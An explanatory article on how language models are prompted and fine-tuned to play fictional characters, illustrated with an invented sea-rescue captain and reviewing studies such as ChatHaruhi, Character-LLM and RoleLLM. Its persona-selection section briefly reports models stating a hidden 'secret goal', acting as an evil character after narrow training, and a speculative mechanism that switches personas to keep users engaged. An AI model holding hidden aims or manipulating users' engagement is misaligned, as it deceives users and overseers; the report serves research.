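# How language models learn to play a fictional character, and where the imitation fails

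## What it means for a language model to play a character

In character role-play, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, speaks and acts as one particular person, usually a fictional one. People use it for games, companionship, tutoring and interactive fiction. According to a May 2025 industry report cited in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), Character.AI, a chat service that hosts such characters, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

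A developer can get a language model to play a character in two main ways. One is to put a character profile, a written description of the character, into the text the model reads before it answers, often with some of the character's own lines. The other is to train the model further on footage, which here means any record of the character, such as scripts, subtitles, interviews, film and video clips.

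The worked examples use Captain Ilsa Wren, a character in an invented television series, "Far Harbour", set at a sea-rescue station in 1911. Wren speaks in short sentences, calls everyone by surname, never apologises, and will break an order to save a life. Her brother drowned and she does not talk about it. Her colleague, Commander Thea Rook, is just as terse and just as good a sailor, but she keeps to the regulations and makes jokes when she is frightened. Wren trusts Rook completely until the last season, when she learns that Rook falsified the station log on the night Wren's brother died. Because the series is invented, neither woman appears in any model's pretraining data. Where an example needs a famous character, we assume that the series had an audience, a fan wiki and reviews.

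### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). To produce any reply, in character or not, the surrounding software repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

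Dialogue is hard to predict without some model of who is speaking. In an invented "Far Harbour" script, a fishing boat is sinking at night and someone has just asked whether to launch. If the next line opens with Wren's name, a short order to launch is a good prediction. If it opens with Rook's name, the same order is unlikely, because she follows the regulations, which require waiting until dawn. Only the name differs, so a predictor that does well in both cases must have some information about what each woman wants and how she talks.

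Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent who probably produced the text, and that those properties then influence what it generates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on what Linda believes and what David wants.

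A persona is the bundle of traits, knowledge, values and manner of speech that a model displays as one speaker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it in terms of data, as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Wren should likewise sound different at a funeral and in a storm, so a test should not reward identical phrasing in both.

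### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting text from a vast collection of books, news, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no fixed identity. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and has it write the assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues mention an early assistant of this kind that relied on fourteen sample conversations.

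Post-training then uses dialogues of this form to adjust the model's weights, making helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the default assistant, the helpful persona that a chat model shows when nobody has assigned it another role.

Developers usually first give a chat model another role through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 32 trains two matrices of 4,096 by 32, or about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This suits personas well because each can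 have its own set of added matrices, called an adapter, on one shared frozen model. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses this setup and starts every adapter at zero change, so all the personas behave exactly like the original model before training.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They change with every token, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Some traits correspond to an activation direction, which is a direction in the space of these numbers along which the trait gets stronger or weaker.

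### Weights and context

A model's information about a character comes from its weights or from its context, meaning the prompt and the conversation so far. If "Far Harbour" were famous, the pretraining data would have included its scripts, fan wiki, reviews and years of argument about Wren's decisions, and a one-line instruction to play her might be enough. Because "Far Harbour" does not exist, the context has to supply everything about her. If the prompt gave only her name, the model would have to guess what she is like from the rank and the sound of "Ilsa".

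*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the methods into parametric training, which changes the model's weights, and nonparametric prompting, which doesn't. Training must be repeated for each new persona and can damage what the model learned before. Prompting makes it easy to add new characters, but the profile and sample lines take up room in the model's limited context. Wang and colleagues tie the choice to the type of model, with prompting for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude and fine-tuning for open ones. But some closed models can be fine-tuned too. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of what models pick up from stories, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface.

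Fine-tuning can also move a persona from the context into the weights. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* does this deliberately by withholding the persona's description from the prompt during training, so that the adapter has to produce the behaviour without it. Its personas are styles of assistance, but the same procedure would apply to a fictional character, such as a captain.

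The prompt can conflict with what a model learned about a famous character in training. It might give Wren a living brother, for example, when the model learned that he drowned. *ACTOR* (2026), which has models choose a literary character's next action, handles this by instructing the model to treat the supplied profile, memories and scene as the complete history and to ignore prior knowledge of the novel. This instruction does not remove that knowledge from the weights. The paper also runs the task with the book's identity, the profile or the memories removed, and such comparisons are a better guide to how much the prompt and the weights each contribute.

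Once a model has a good profile of a character, what it learned about that character in training may add little. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 characters from 34 well-known works with 102 generated for the study. All the profiles followed one template and ran to roughly 550 to 620 words. Five open models played the characters, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's replies) rated the results. In single-turn interviews, average scores were between 4.4 and 4.7, and the known and generated characters differed by at most 0.07. In longer scenes with several characters, the generated ones scored somewhat higher, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models. Jun and colleagues caution that these results apply to rich profiles, and that familiarity may still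 matter when the profile is sparse. This matters in practice because many users type only a name and one sentence.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed the "persona selection model", a theory of why a text predictor behaves like a particular character. They argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots from films. Post-training then selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a user who talks to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the language model is writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares this character to Hamlet, whose beliefs and aims people can discuss sensibly although he is not real.

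Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot has no true voice of its own and role-plays whatever character its prompt outlines, drawing on the novels, screenplays and interview transcripts in its training text. They added that it maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation continues, unlike an actor with a script, who commits to one role in advance.

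*The persona selection model* also states its account formally in terms of probability. Pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example, an input x with a desired output y, then counts as evidence about the Assistant. It adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y and takes weight from the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again.

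Suppose a script page has lost its speaker names, and Wren and Rook are equally likely to have the next line. The line is an order to launch against regulations, which in this invented example has a probability of 0.30 if Wren is speaking and 0.05 if Rook is. The chance that the speaker is Wren rises from 50 per cent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), about 86 per cent, and predictions for the rest of her speech should shift accordingly. According to the theory, post-training shifts the model's predictions towards some characters in roughly the same way, but by changing the weights instead of the context. The arithmetic describes the model's behaviour, and the theory does not require the network to store a table of characters.

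Part of the evidence comes from training experiments with unexpected side effects. One model learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil Terminator of the first when the prompt gave the year as 1984, when that film is set. Another learned to use archaic names for birds and began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Training seems to have picked out a character or a period, and the model then drew on what else it had learned about it, since simply copying phrases would explain neither result. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for why training a model in one narrow bad habit can change its behavior elsewhere. A model fine-tuned on a famous character may therefore produce parts of the character that the training data left out, as in the Terminator case.

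The behaviour of finished assistants gives weaker support. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model simulating a human might say this, but so might a program that merely repeats common human phrases. Claude Opus 4 provides stronger evidence. When researchers started its reply with words about a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock aim of rogue machines in writing about AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably learned it from such writing.

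Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the Assistant draws on patterns learned in pretraining. A pattern of activations that appears when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma also appears when it reads stories about characters who face one. When researchers add patterns that respond to human secrecy or sarcasm in ordinary text, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic. The "Assistant Axis", an activation direction that tracks how assistant-like a model is, already exists in base models. Marks and colleagues concede that patterns which survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case the research would overcount them.

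If post-training selects from traits learned in pretraining, a base model should already have those traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 saved stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At each stage they prompted for text that showed a trait and text that showed its opposite, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted one average from the other to get the trait's direction. Adding a scaled copy of this direction to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. Working directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from the base model still steered the finished chat model. This is good evidence for the selection half of the theory, but the study covered only four broad traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), and humour had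 barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A direction for rudeness also captures far less than a specific character, such as a captain with a dead brother and a particular way of giving orders.

Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with the theory that the model is playing a character. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then took it back in the next sentence. No plausible character talks like that. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the model simulating the character, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water passes the mistake on to a character. They may be right, but this defence makes the theory hard to refute, since any strange output can be attributed to poor simulation. *Story Imprinting* raises a different problem, because its models took on arbitrary quirks from human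 characters who merely resembled the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour. At one extreme, in what they call the shoggoth view, after a monster from horror fiction, the underlying model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, in the operating-system view, the model is a neutral simulator and every aim belongs to a simulated character. In an intermediate "router" view, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to keep users engaged, although no single persona has that goal.

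The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves as a plain text predictor outside the Assistant character. Claude Opus 4.6 did so when given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, continuing it as a fragment of a programming notebook. A coin-toss experiment gave contrary evidence. Models were given a user's message that promised one task for heads and another for tails, and broke off just before the result. When heads led to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and tails to a harmful one, the model continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Its base model stayed near 50 per cent over many variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing the user's words, so preferences like the Assistant's had affected what it wrote for another speaker. Anthropic is also unsure whether the theory will last, because longer and heavier post-training could make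 models less persona-like.

The theory describes the default assistant, but it can be extended to an assigned character. When a system prompt tells a chat model to be the invented Captain Wren, the model may simulate Wren directly, or it may simulate the Assistant playing Wren. Marks and colleagues discuss similar layers for the Assistant itself, and distinguish a faithful actor, who sets personal aims aside while in character, from an unfaithful one, who lets them change the performance. If the model simulates Wren directly, her lapses should come from sparse or muddled information about her. If the Assistant is playing her, its own habits should show through, such as apologising when Wren never would. The coin-toss result makes this plausible, though it did not involve an assigned character.

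## Prompting with a profile and the character's own lines

The simplest way to have a chat model play Captain Wren is to tell it to act like her, answer in her tone and vocabulary, and know everything she knows. *ChatHaruhi* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of such prompts. They depend on what the model happens to remember about the work, "know everything" is too vague to stop the model from inventing facts, and the model's own way of talking still comes through. Li and colleagues therefore added scenes from the original work to the prompt. Their system is named after Haruhi Suzumiya, an anime heroine and the first of the 32 characters they built with it.

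### Building a store of scenes

For a television series, Li and colleagues began with the subtitles or automatic speech recognition. They identified the speakers with a voice-recognition model trained on some labelled lines. A person then corrected the errors and cut the transcript into scenes. This often meant watching the show again, and the team did it for only two characters. For novels, a language model recorded who spoke or acted in each sentence. A small program then cut that record into short segments with few speakers and little narration.

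A stored scene must contain at least one line from somebody else, followed by the character's reply. It can also keep narration, actions and other speakers, because the exchange may make no sense without them.

A character's full store is usually far too long for the prompt, so the system selects scenes for each question. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar vectors. The system computes a vector f(d) for every scene d and a vector f(q) for the user's question q, then ranks the scenes by cosine similarity:

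similarity(q, d) = f(q) · f(d) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(d)‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. With GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues limited the retrieved scenes to 1,500 tokens in total, and they recommend keeping each scene short so that one does not crowd out the others.

Suppose a user, playing a new deckhand, asks Wren whether to launch at night against the regulations. In this invented example, a scene where she launches to a sinking herring boat scores 0.83, an inquiry where Rook defends the regulations scores 0.61, and the funeral of Wren's brother scores 0.22. If the scenes are 600, 700 and 500 tokens long, the launch and the inquiry fit under the limit and the funeral is left out.

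### Assembling the prompt

The finished prompt consists of the instruction, the retrieved scenes, the conversation so far and the new question, in that order. For Wren it might look like this, with one of the two scenes shown:

| Part | Text for Wren (invented) | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Act as Captain Ilsa Wren of "Far Harbour", at a sea-rescue station in 1911. Use her tone and vocabulary, and reuse her original lines where they fit. She speaks in short sentences, calls everyone by surname, never apologises, and will break an order to save a life. Her brother drowned and she does not talk about it. | Facts and lasting traits |
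| Retrieved scenes | Night, the slipway. A herring boat is breaking up on the bar. Pike reads out the standing order to wait for dawn. Wren takes the paper from him and says, "Dawn is for the undertaker, Pike. Launch." | Manner of speech, and her conduct in a similar situation |
| History | Hale, the new deckhand, has told Wren that he cannot swim. She has put him on the winch. | Recent context |
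| Question | Hale reports a man clinging to a mast and says that Commander Rook wants to wait for daylight. What are his orders? | The thing she must respond to |

A good reply would be "We launch. Hale, the winch."

Li and colleagues included the request to reuse original lines because they noticed that chat models tend to avoid repeating text from the prompt. They suspected that post-training causes this, since it includes many requests for several different answers. They also put the personality description at the end of the instruction, because otherwise too much of the model's own style remained. The replies were quite sensitive to this description, and if it mentioned a verbal tic, the tic would appear in the replies.

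Without the instruction, the model would know only what the retrieved scenes show, and the launch scene does not reveal that Wren's brother drowned. Without the scenes, it would have a list of traits but no example of how she talks, and would probably fall back on longer and politer sentences. Without the history, it might order Hale into the boat. Li and colleagues limit the history to 1,200 tokens, or about six to ten exchanges, so in a longer conversation the model would lose the fact that makes this order a mistake anyway.

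Retrieval can also return the wrong scene. Cosine similarity reflects what a scene is about but not when it happens. If Hale asks whether Wren trusts Rook, the closest match may be the last-season scene in which she learns about the falsified log. A first-season Wren would then make an accusation she has no grounds for yet. If he asks about her brother, the best match may be the one scene in which she speaks of him, and the model would copy an exception as though it were her habit. A chatbot had a related problem when playing Wang Duoyu, a film character who must spend 100 million in a month and keep the task secret. It did not keep the secret well.

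The best evidence for adding scenes is a set of sample replies, though these were selected. In one, the model plays Li Yunlong, an army commander in a Chinese television drama, about whom ChatGPT knew little. A superior accuses him of being addicted to disobeying orders. With the instruction alone, GPT-3.5 had him swear that he would never dare to disobey. With scenes added, it had him argue that he had done it for the troops' morale, which is much more believable from a man who has just broken an order. The paper's abstract claims support from automatic and human evaluations, but its main text describes the quantitative tests and the user study as still in progress. Li and colleagues also used the system to generate training data for fine-tuned models.

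### Rules, memories and personality types

Later researchers changed the form of the material in the prompt. Peng and Shang (2025), in *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, turned the profile into a program. GPT-4.1 rewrites each paragraph of the profile as a function that takes a scene and returns statements about what the character should do. Where a condition needs judgement, the program puts a question to the role-playing model, which answers yes, no or unknown. A rule for Wren could be:

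```
if check_condition(scene, "Is someone's life in danger?"):
    if check_condition(scene, "Do orders forbid a rescue?"):
        triggered_statements.append("Wren breaks the order and launches")
```

The model then writes the reply from the triggered statements, so it no longer has to find the relevant sentence in a long description. A program can also set exact probabilities and could, for example, have Rook make a joke in 60 per cent of frightening scenes. Models follow such proportions badly when the profile states them in words. One model that was supposed to play rock, paper and scissors equally often strongly favoured rock.

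Peng and Shang tested 83 characters on 5,141 scenes from plot summaries on Fandom, a site that hosts fan wikis. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, predicted what the character would do next. GPT-4.1 then compared the prediction with the original story and gave it 100 points if the story supported it, 0 if the story contradicted it and 50 if the story did neither.

| Profile in the prompt | Main characters | Minor characters |
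|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary text | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Program | 68.4 | 69.9 |

The text profile added little, and for the main characters of *A Game of Thrones* the score was lower with it than with no profile (61.5 against 64.9). Peng and Shang report that the advantage of programs grows as the model gets smaller. Their tables give this only limited support, since the gain over text for main characters is 2.4 points with both a 1-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. The score also covers only what a character does, so it is a poor measure of voice. In a breakdown by character, programs worked better for schemers such as Littlefinger, and text for emotionally expressive characters. A rule would suit Wren's decision to launch, but her silence about her brother might be better described in prose.

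*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) keeps the profile as text but organises it as memories. Below a summary and a list of core traits, it has entries for recurring situations. Each entry records the character's mood, behaviour and reasoning in that situation, the period of the story to which it applies, and phrases that should cue it. An entry for Wren might cover night launches, with "wait for dawn" as a cue. Another might cover her distrust of Rook and apply only to the last season. The prompt has the model adopt the core traits, pick the entry that fits the conversation, check the limits on time and knowledge, and then write the reply. No separate program retrieves the entries. They all stay in the prompt, so the model itself has to ignore the last-season entry when the conversation is set earlier.

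This format raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 7.11 with a narrative summary to 7.61, and Qwen3-8B's from 7.95 to 8.12, on a ten-point scale averaged over eight measures in English and Chinese. The much larger Qwen3-Max did not improve, scoring 8.08 with the summary and 8.07 with this format. For Qwen3-8B, an ordinary profile card, with headings but no situations or steps, did no better than the narrative summary. For Qwen3-4B, the organised memories alone raised the score from 7.85 to 7.97, the four steps alone raised it to 7.93, and the two together raised it to 8.07.

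These differences are small and come from single runs on single replies. One result also goes against the explanation that the format helps a model choose the right memory. On the measure of that ability, Qwen3-8B's score rose in Chinese but fell from 8.03 to 7.56 in English.

A simpler addition to the prompt is the character's personality type. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) used the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or categories. They replaced each character's name with a placeholder, then added the type's four letters and an explanation of the categories to the prompt. They took the type from the model's in-character answers to a 60-item questionnaire, from an in-character interview with the model, or from votes on a fan website.

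The effect varied across the three models, none of which is current. With the questionnaire type, GPT-4o's score for consistency with the character rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from 2.898 to 2.887. Results were similar with the Big Five, which describe a person by scores on five continuous traits. GPT-4o rose from 2.873 to 2.955 and Llama stayed at 3.064, though the fan website had Big Five scores for only nine characters in this benchmark.

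Types from the questionnaire worked about as well as types from the fan votes, even though the questionnaire types contained no new facts about the character. The model had inferred them from a profile already in its prompt. Peng and Chen suggest that models have read a great deal about how MBTI types behave, which would make the four letters a useful shorthand. The letters could not replace the profile, because Wren and Rook might well have the same type, and it would not show which of them breaks the regulations.

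### Taking the persona text away

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, removed the persona text to see what it contributed. They stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts part-way through and had each of six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play all the main characters from that point. They used only recent or unpublished works that none of the models could recognise or continue.

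Each character had a long card covering speech, values, relationships and typical reactions. It also listed what the character did not know and could not do. For example, Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, could not read or write fluently.

At five points in each story, the researchers interviewed the characters without letting the interviews affect the plot, and an LLM judge scored the answers against the card. With the card in the prompt, average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100 for every model, and the typical character's scores did not decline over the story. The researchers also ran all 40 stories on GPT-5.5 without the card, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories in the prompt. The averages fell to about 79, and the traits score dropped by 13 points between the first interview and the last. At first the model could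 infer much of the character from the setting and earlier scenes, but this became less reliable as the story went on. The median traits score was still 90, but a fifth of the characters ended below 60, compared with one in a hundred with the card.

The card had less influence on what the characters did. For 2,824 decisions, Zhang and colleagues compared the character's action with the one the same model chose when they removed the card for that decision only. They graded both actions by how hard the character pushed, from giving way, through open opposition, to using force, threats or deception. In about three quarters of the decisions, the card supported the choice the model made without it. The card demonstrably changed the grade to one it supported in only 7 to 18 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. This probably underestimates the card's influence, because the card had already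 shaped the earlier events that remained in the prompt.

A character could also describe itself perfectly and then act differently. Isolde Varne's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she scored 100 for traits at every interview. Yet when the card called for a forceful act, Claude Sonnet 5 had her back down, just as it did without the card. Across all six models, actions fell short of the card in 8 per cent of the cases that called for open opposition and 20 per cent of those that called for crossing a moral line. So a prompted Wren would probably defy the order and launch, but she would be less likely to follow a script that had her threaten the harbourmaster with a pistol. One judge model produced all these grades, and only the researchers themselves checked it.

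### When a prompt is enough, and what it costs

Prompting is probably enough when the model is capable, the profile is detailed and the character rarely has to go much further than the model would on its own. Small models gain more from a carefully organised profile. A longer profile may do little to reduce the caution that Zhang and colleagues found, since Isolde's card was already clear. They leave open whether fine-tuning would.

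The main drawback is the long prompt, which must be sent again for every reply. ChatHaruhi allows up to 2,700 tokens for scenes and history, so a hundred replies can use up to 270,000 tokens, not counting the instruction and the questions. Some providers charge less when the opening of a prompt stays the same. This helps with a fixed profile, but not with retrieved scenes, which change with the question.

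In *ANIMASK*, the GPT-5.5 stories used 87.3 million prompt tokens with long cards and 38.2 million without them, over almost the same number of calls. The difference is only a rough measure of how many tokens the cards add, because the stories developed differently and many of the calls went to the models that ran the story world.

Profiles written as programs put fewer statements in the final prompt, but each condition in the program requires another call to a model. When Peng and Shang split profiles by sentence instead of by paragraph, they nearly tripled the computation for a marginal gain.

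## Fine-tuning on scripts, scenes and interviews

Fine-tuning can reduce the need for a long prompt, but how much the model learns about Captain Wren depends on the training material, because scripts, scenes and interviews each show a different side of her.

### What each kind of footage teaches

Scripted lines mainly teach voice: word choice, sentence length and forms of address. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses original film dialogue because machine-written dialogue often loses colloquial phrases and dramatic nuances. But lines alone rarely explain what a character does, and a line like "Launch" could come from any impatient officer. In an early experiment, Li and colleagues found that chatbots fine-tuned on a character's dialogue made up more facts. They also note that many minor characters have too few lines to train on.

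When a character has few lines, a developer can have a language model write more. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) trains on synthetic pairs, each a neutral sentence and a version in the character's style. For Wren, "We should not wait until morning" might be paired with "Dawn is for the undertaker." Because both sentences have the same meaning, the model can learn her style from a sentence about almost anything, but it will also learn any mistakes in the synthetic lines.

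Narrated scenes add the setting, the other people and what the character does. This matters a good deal for Wren, who does not talk about her brother. If someone mentions him and she goes back to splicing a rope, a transcript of the dialogue would leave out her response. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of scenes from novels, lets a character answer with only an action or a thought, so a model can learn that kind of silence too. But narrated scenes also contain the narrator's voice, which a developer has to keep separate from the character's.

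In an in-story interview, such as Wren's evidence to an inquiry, the character answers questions about herself in a format close to a chatbot conversation. Her answers show what she knew on that date and what she was willing to admit. But she is also guarded, so a model trained mostly on the inquiry might be just as evasive when a deckhand asks where the ropes are.

An actor's interview is riskier. Suppose the actress who plays Wren tells a magazine, "I think Ilsa is frightened all the time. I'm so sorry for her in the last season." The actress is speaking as herself. She says she is sorry, uses Wren's first name and knows how the series ends, and Wren does none of these things. If a program labels the answer as Wren's because her name is in the headline, training will make the model more likely to do all three when it plays her. The remark about fear could still be useful in the profile,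 as one person's interpretation. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, suggest interviews as material for future work, but their training data came from encyclopedia pages. They did not test actors' interviews, so this warning is based on how training works.

### Turning a scene into training records

In an invented scene, set at night in a boathouse, Rook has the regulations open and says, "Dawn, Captain. Page nine." Wren thinks about how long a man can last in that water and says, "We launch." Rook looks at the surf and says, "I only ask because I've just paid for these boots." Wren hands her an oar and says, "Then row, Rook."

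In *CoSER*, Wang and colleagues make a separate record for each character in a conversation. Every record has an instruction followed by the full dialogue, and the model trains only on the chosen character's messages. Wren's record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Text (invented) | Does the model train to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | You are Captain Ilsa Wren. It is night in the boathouse, and a man is clinging to a wreck. You want to reach him before he drowns. Profiles of Wren and Rook follow. | No |
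| Rook | "Dawn, Captain. Page nine." | No |
| Wren | Thought: an hour in that water, no more. Speech: "We launch." | Yes |
| Rook | Action: looks at the surf. Speech: "I only ask because I've just paid for these boots." | No |
| Wren | Action: hands her an oar. Speech: "Then row, Rook." | Yes |

Rook's record has the same dialogue with the last column reversed. It should leave out Wren's thought, since Rook cannot hear it.

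A developer can also split the scene by turn, making each of Wren's two messages a separate record that includes the text before it. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) does this for a model that produces speech. Either way, Wren's second message depends on Rook's joke, so the joke has to stay in the record.

### The masked loss

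Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For role-play, the usual loss is the average of −log p over the character's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | all the text before yₜ)

N is the number of tokens in the character's messages, and the sum covers only those tokens. The other tokens are masked, which means the model receives them as context but they don't count toward the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for training on prompts and responses, and notes that programmers mask a token by labeling it −100.

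Suppose that "We launch." is three tokens, "We", "launch" and the full stop, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average to a loss of about 0.77. More than half of the total comes from "launch", so raising its probability can lower the loss the most. If it rises to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the loss falls to about 0.54.

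Lowering the loss makes Wren's actual words more likely in that situation. Over hundreds of scenes, the loss falls most when the model learns patterns that many scenes share, such as short sentences, surnames and orders to launch. A model can therefore learn a manner of speech that no record describes.

The loss doesn't separately measure whether a reply is in character. "Get the boat out" would suit Wren and "I'm so sorry, we must wait" would not, but neither matches the script. The loss also doesn't teach the model what Wren doesn't know, unless some records show her not knowing it. And during training the model reads the scriptwriter's earlier lines, whereas in a real conversation it has to continue from its own, including the bad ones.

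A low loss on new text does not guarantee better acting. Shao and colleagues kept training their models while the loss on held-out scenes was rising, because the replies seemed better in preliminary tests. They then used ten questions to choose by hand between the versions from the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

### Character-LLM: scenes from an encyclopedia page

Shao and colleagues wanted to give a model a character's experiences as well as a way of talking. They chose nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Hermione Granger and Lord Voldemort, and started with each one's Wikipedia page, if there was one. They gave the page to GPT-3.5 in pieces. For each piece, it generated several plausible scenes, each with a place and a short background. It then expanded every scene into a script containing dialogue and the thoughts of the main character only.

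This produced between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes per character, averaging about 750,000 words in total. Only the outline came from the source, and GPT-3.5 invented most of the detail. For Wren, one sentence on a fan wiki saying her brother drowned could become a dozen invented scenes of the search, the funeral and the weeks after.

Shao and colleagues also wanted to prevent "character hallucination", in which a reply contradicts the character's story or shows knowledge the character could not have. They added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone keeps asking about things outside the character's world and the character is baffled. In one for Wren, a visitor might ask why the station has no radar, and she would ask what radar is and tell him to mind the winch. In the paper's example, a Beethoven model trained without such scenes answered a request for a sorting program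 in Python, while one trained with them replied that it did not understand the question. The training teaches the model when to act confused without removing its knowledge of Python.

Each character got a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from 2023, so that one character's memories could not leak into another's. Training took about an hour on eight A100 data-centre graphics processors.

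The researchers tested the models by interviewing them with 857 single questions and 450 longer exchanges, most of them written by ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 7 for memory, values, personality, avoiding hallucination and staying in character over several turns. The tuned models did better than Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models of the same size, on everything except values, and came close to ChatGPT overall. Shao and colleagues suspect that shorter replies lowered their models' scores on values.

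GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes and also graded the interviews, so it may have favoured text like its own. The tuned models had also learned from more than a thousand scenes, while the others had one paragraph about the character in their prompts, so the test doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more information. A fairer comparison would have put some of the scenes in the other models' prompts.

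The judge may also have missed mistakes. In a reply the paper praises for its memories and emotion, Beethoven says his mother worked as a seamstress to support him in his early years in Vienna. But she died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Invented scenes can give a character vivid memories of things that never happened, and few readers would notice if the character were obscure.

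### Many characters in one model

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *RoleLLM*, trained one model on many characters. They took 95 English-speaking and five Chinese characters from film and television scripts and built a set of 168,093 examples. About 148,000 are ordinary requests that GPT-4 answered in a character's voice. When asked to count the items in a list of three fruits, Hannibal Lecter replies "Three, my dear" and admires the selection. The other 20,000 or so are questions about the characters, which GPT-3.5 wrote and answered from pieces of their profiles. They then trained LLaMA 7B on the English examples with LoRA, computing the loss only on the responses.

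They also trained a model directly on conversations from the scripts. The table shows the word overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 100, for new questions to characters in the training data and for questions to ten characters who were not in it.

| Model | Style, trained characters | Knowledge, trained characters | Style, new characters | Knowledge, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | 12.9 | 25.5 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
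| LLaMA 7B, tuned on scripts | 8.3 | 10.8 | – | – |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned on generated examples | 32.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted with retrieved lines | 57.6 | 32.3 | 60.2 | 29.9 |

Fine-tuning on the scripts made the model worse than no tuning. Wang and colleagues blame noise in the script data. The format may have contributed too, because the model was trained on long conversations but tested on single questions. Either way, raw scripts need work before training, such as checking the speaker names and adding the context that a viewer would have seen on screen.

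The results for new characters are more useful today than the comparison with GPT-4, whose own imitations were the reference answers for style. The tuned model could copy a new character's style from a description and some catchphrases, but its answers showed no more knowledge of the character than the untuned model's did. This suggests that the higher knowledge score for trained characters came from learned facts rather than from phrasing answers like GPT-3.5, which would have raised the score for new characters too. A model trained on other sea captains might reproduce Wren's bluntness from a short prompt, but someone would still have to supply the facts about her brother.

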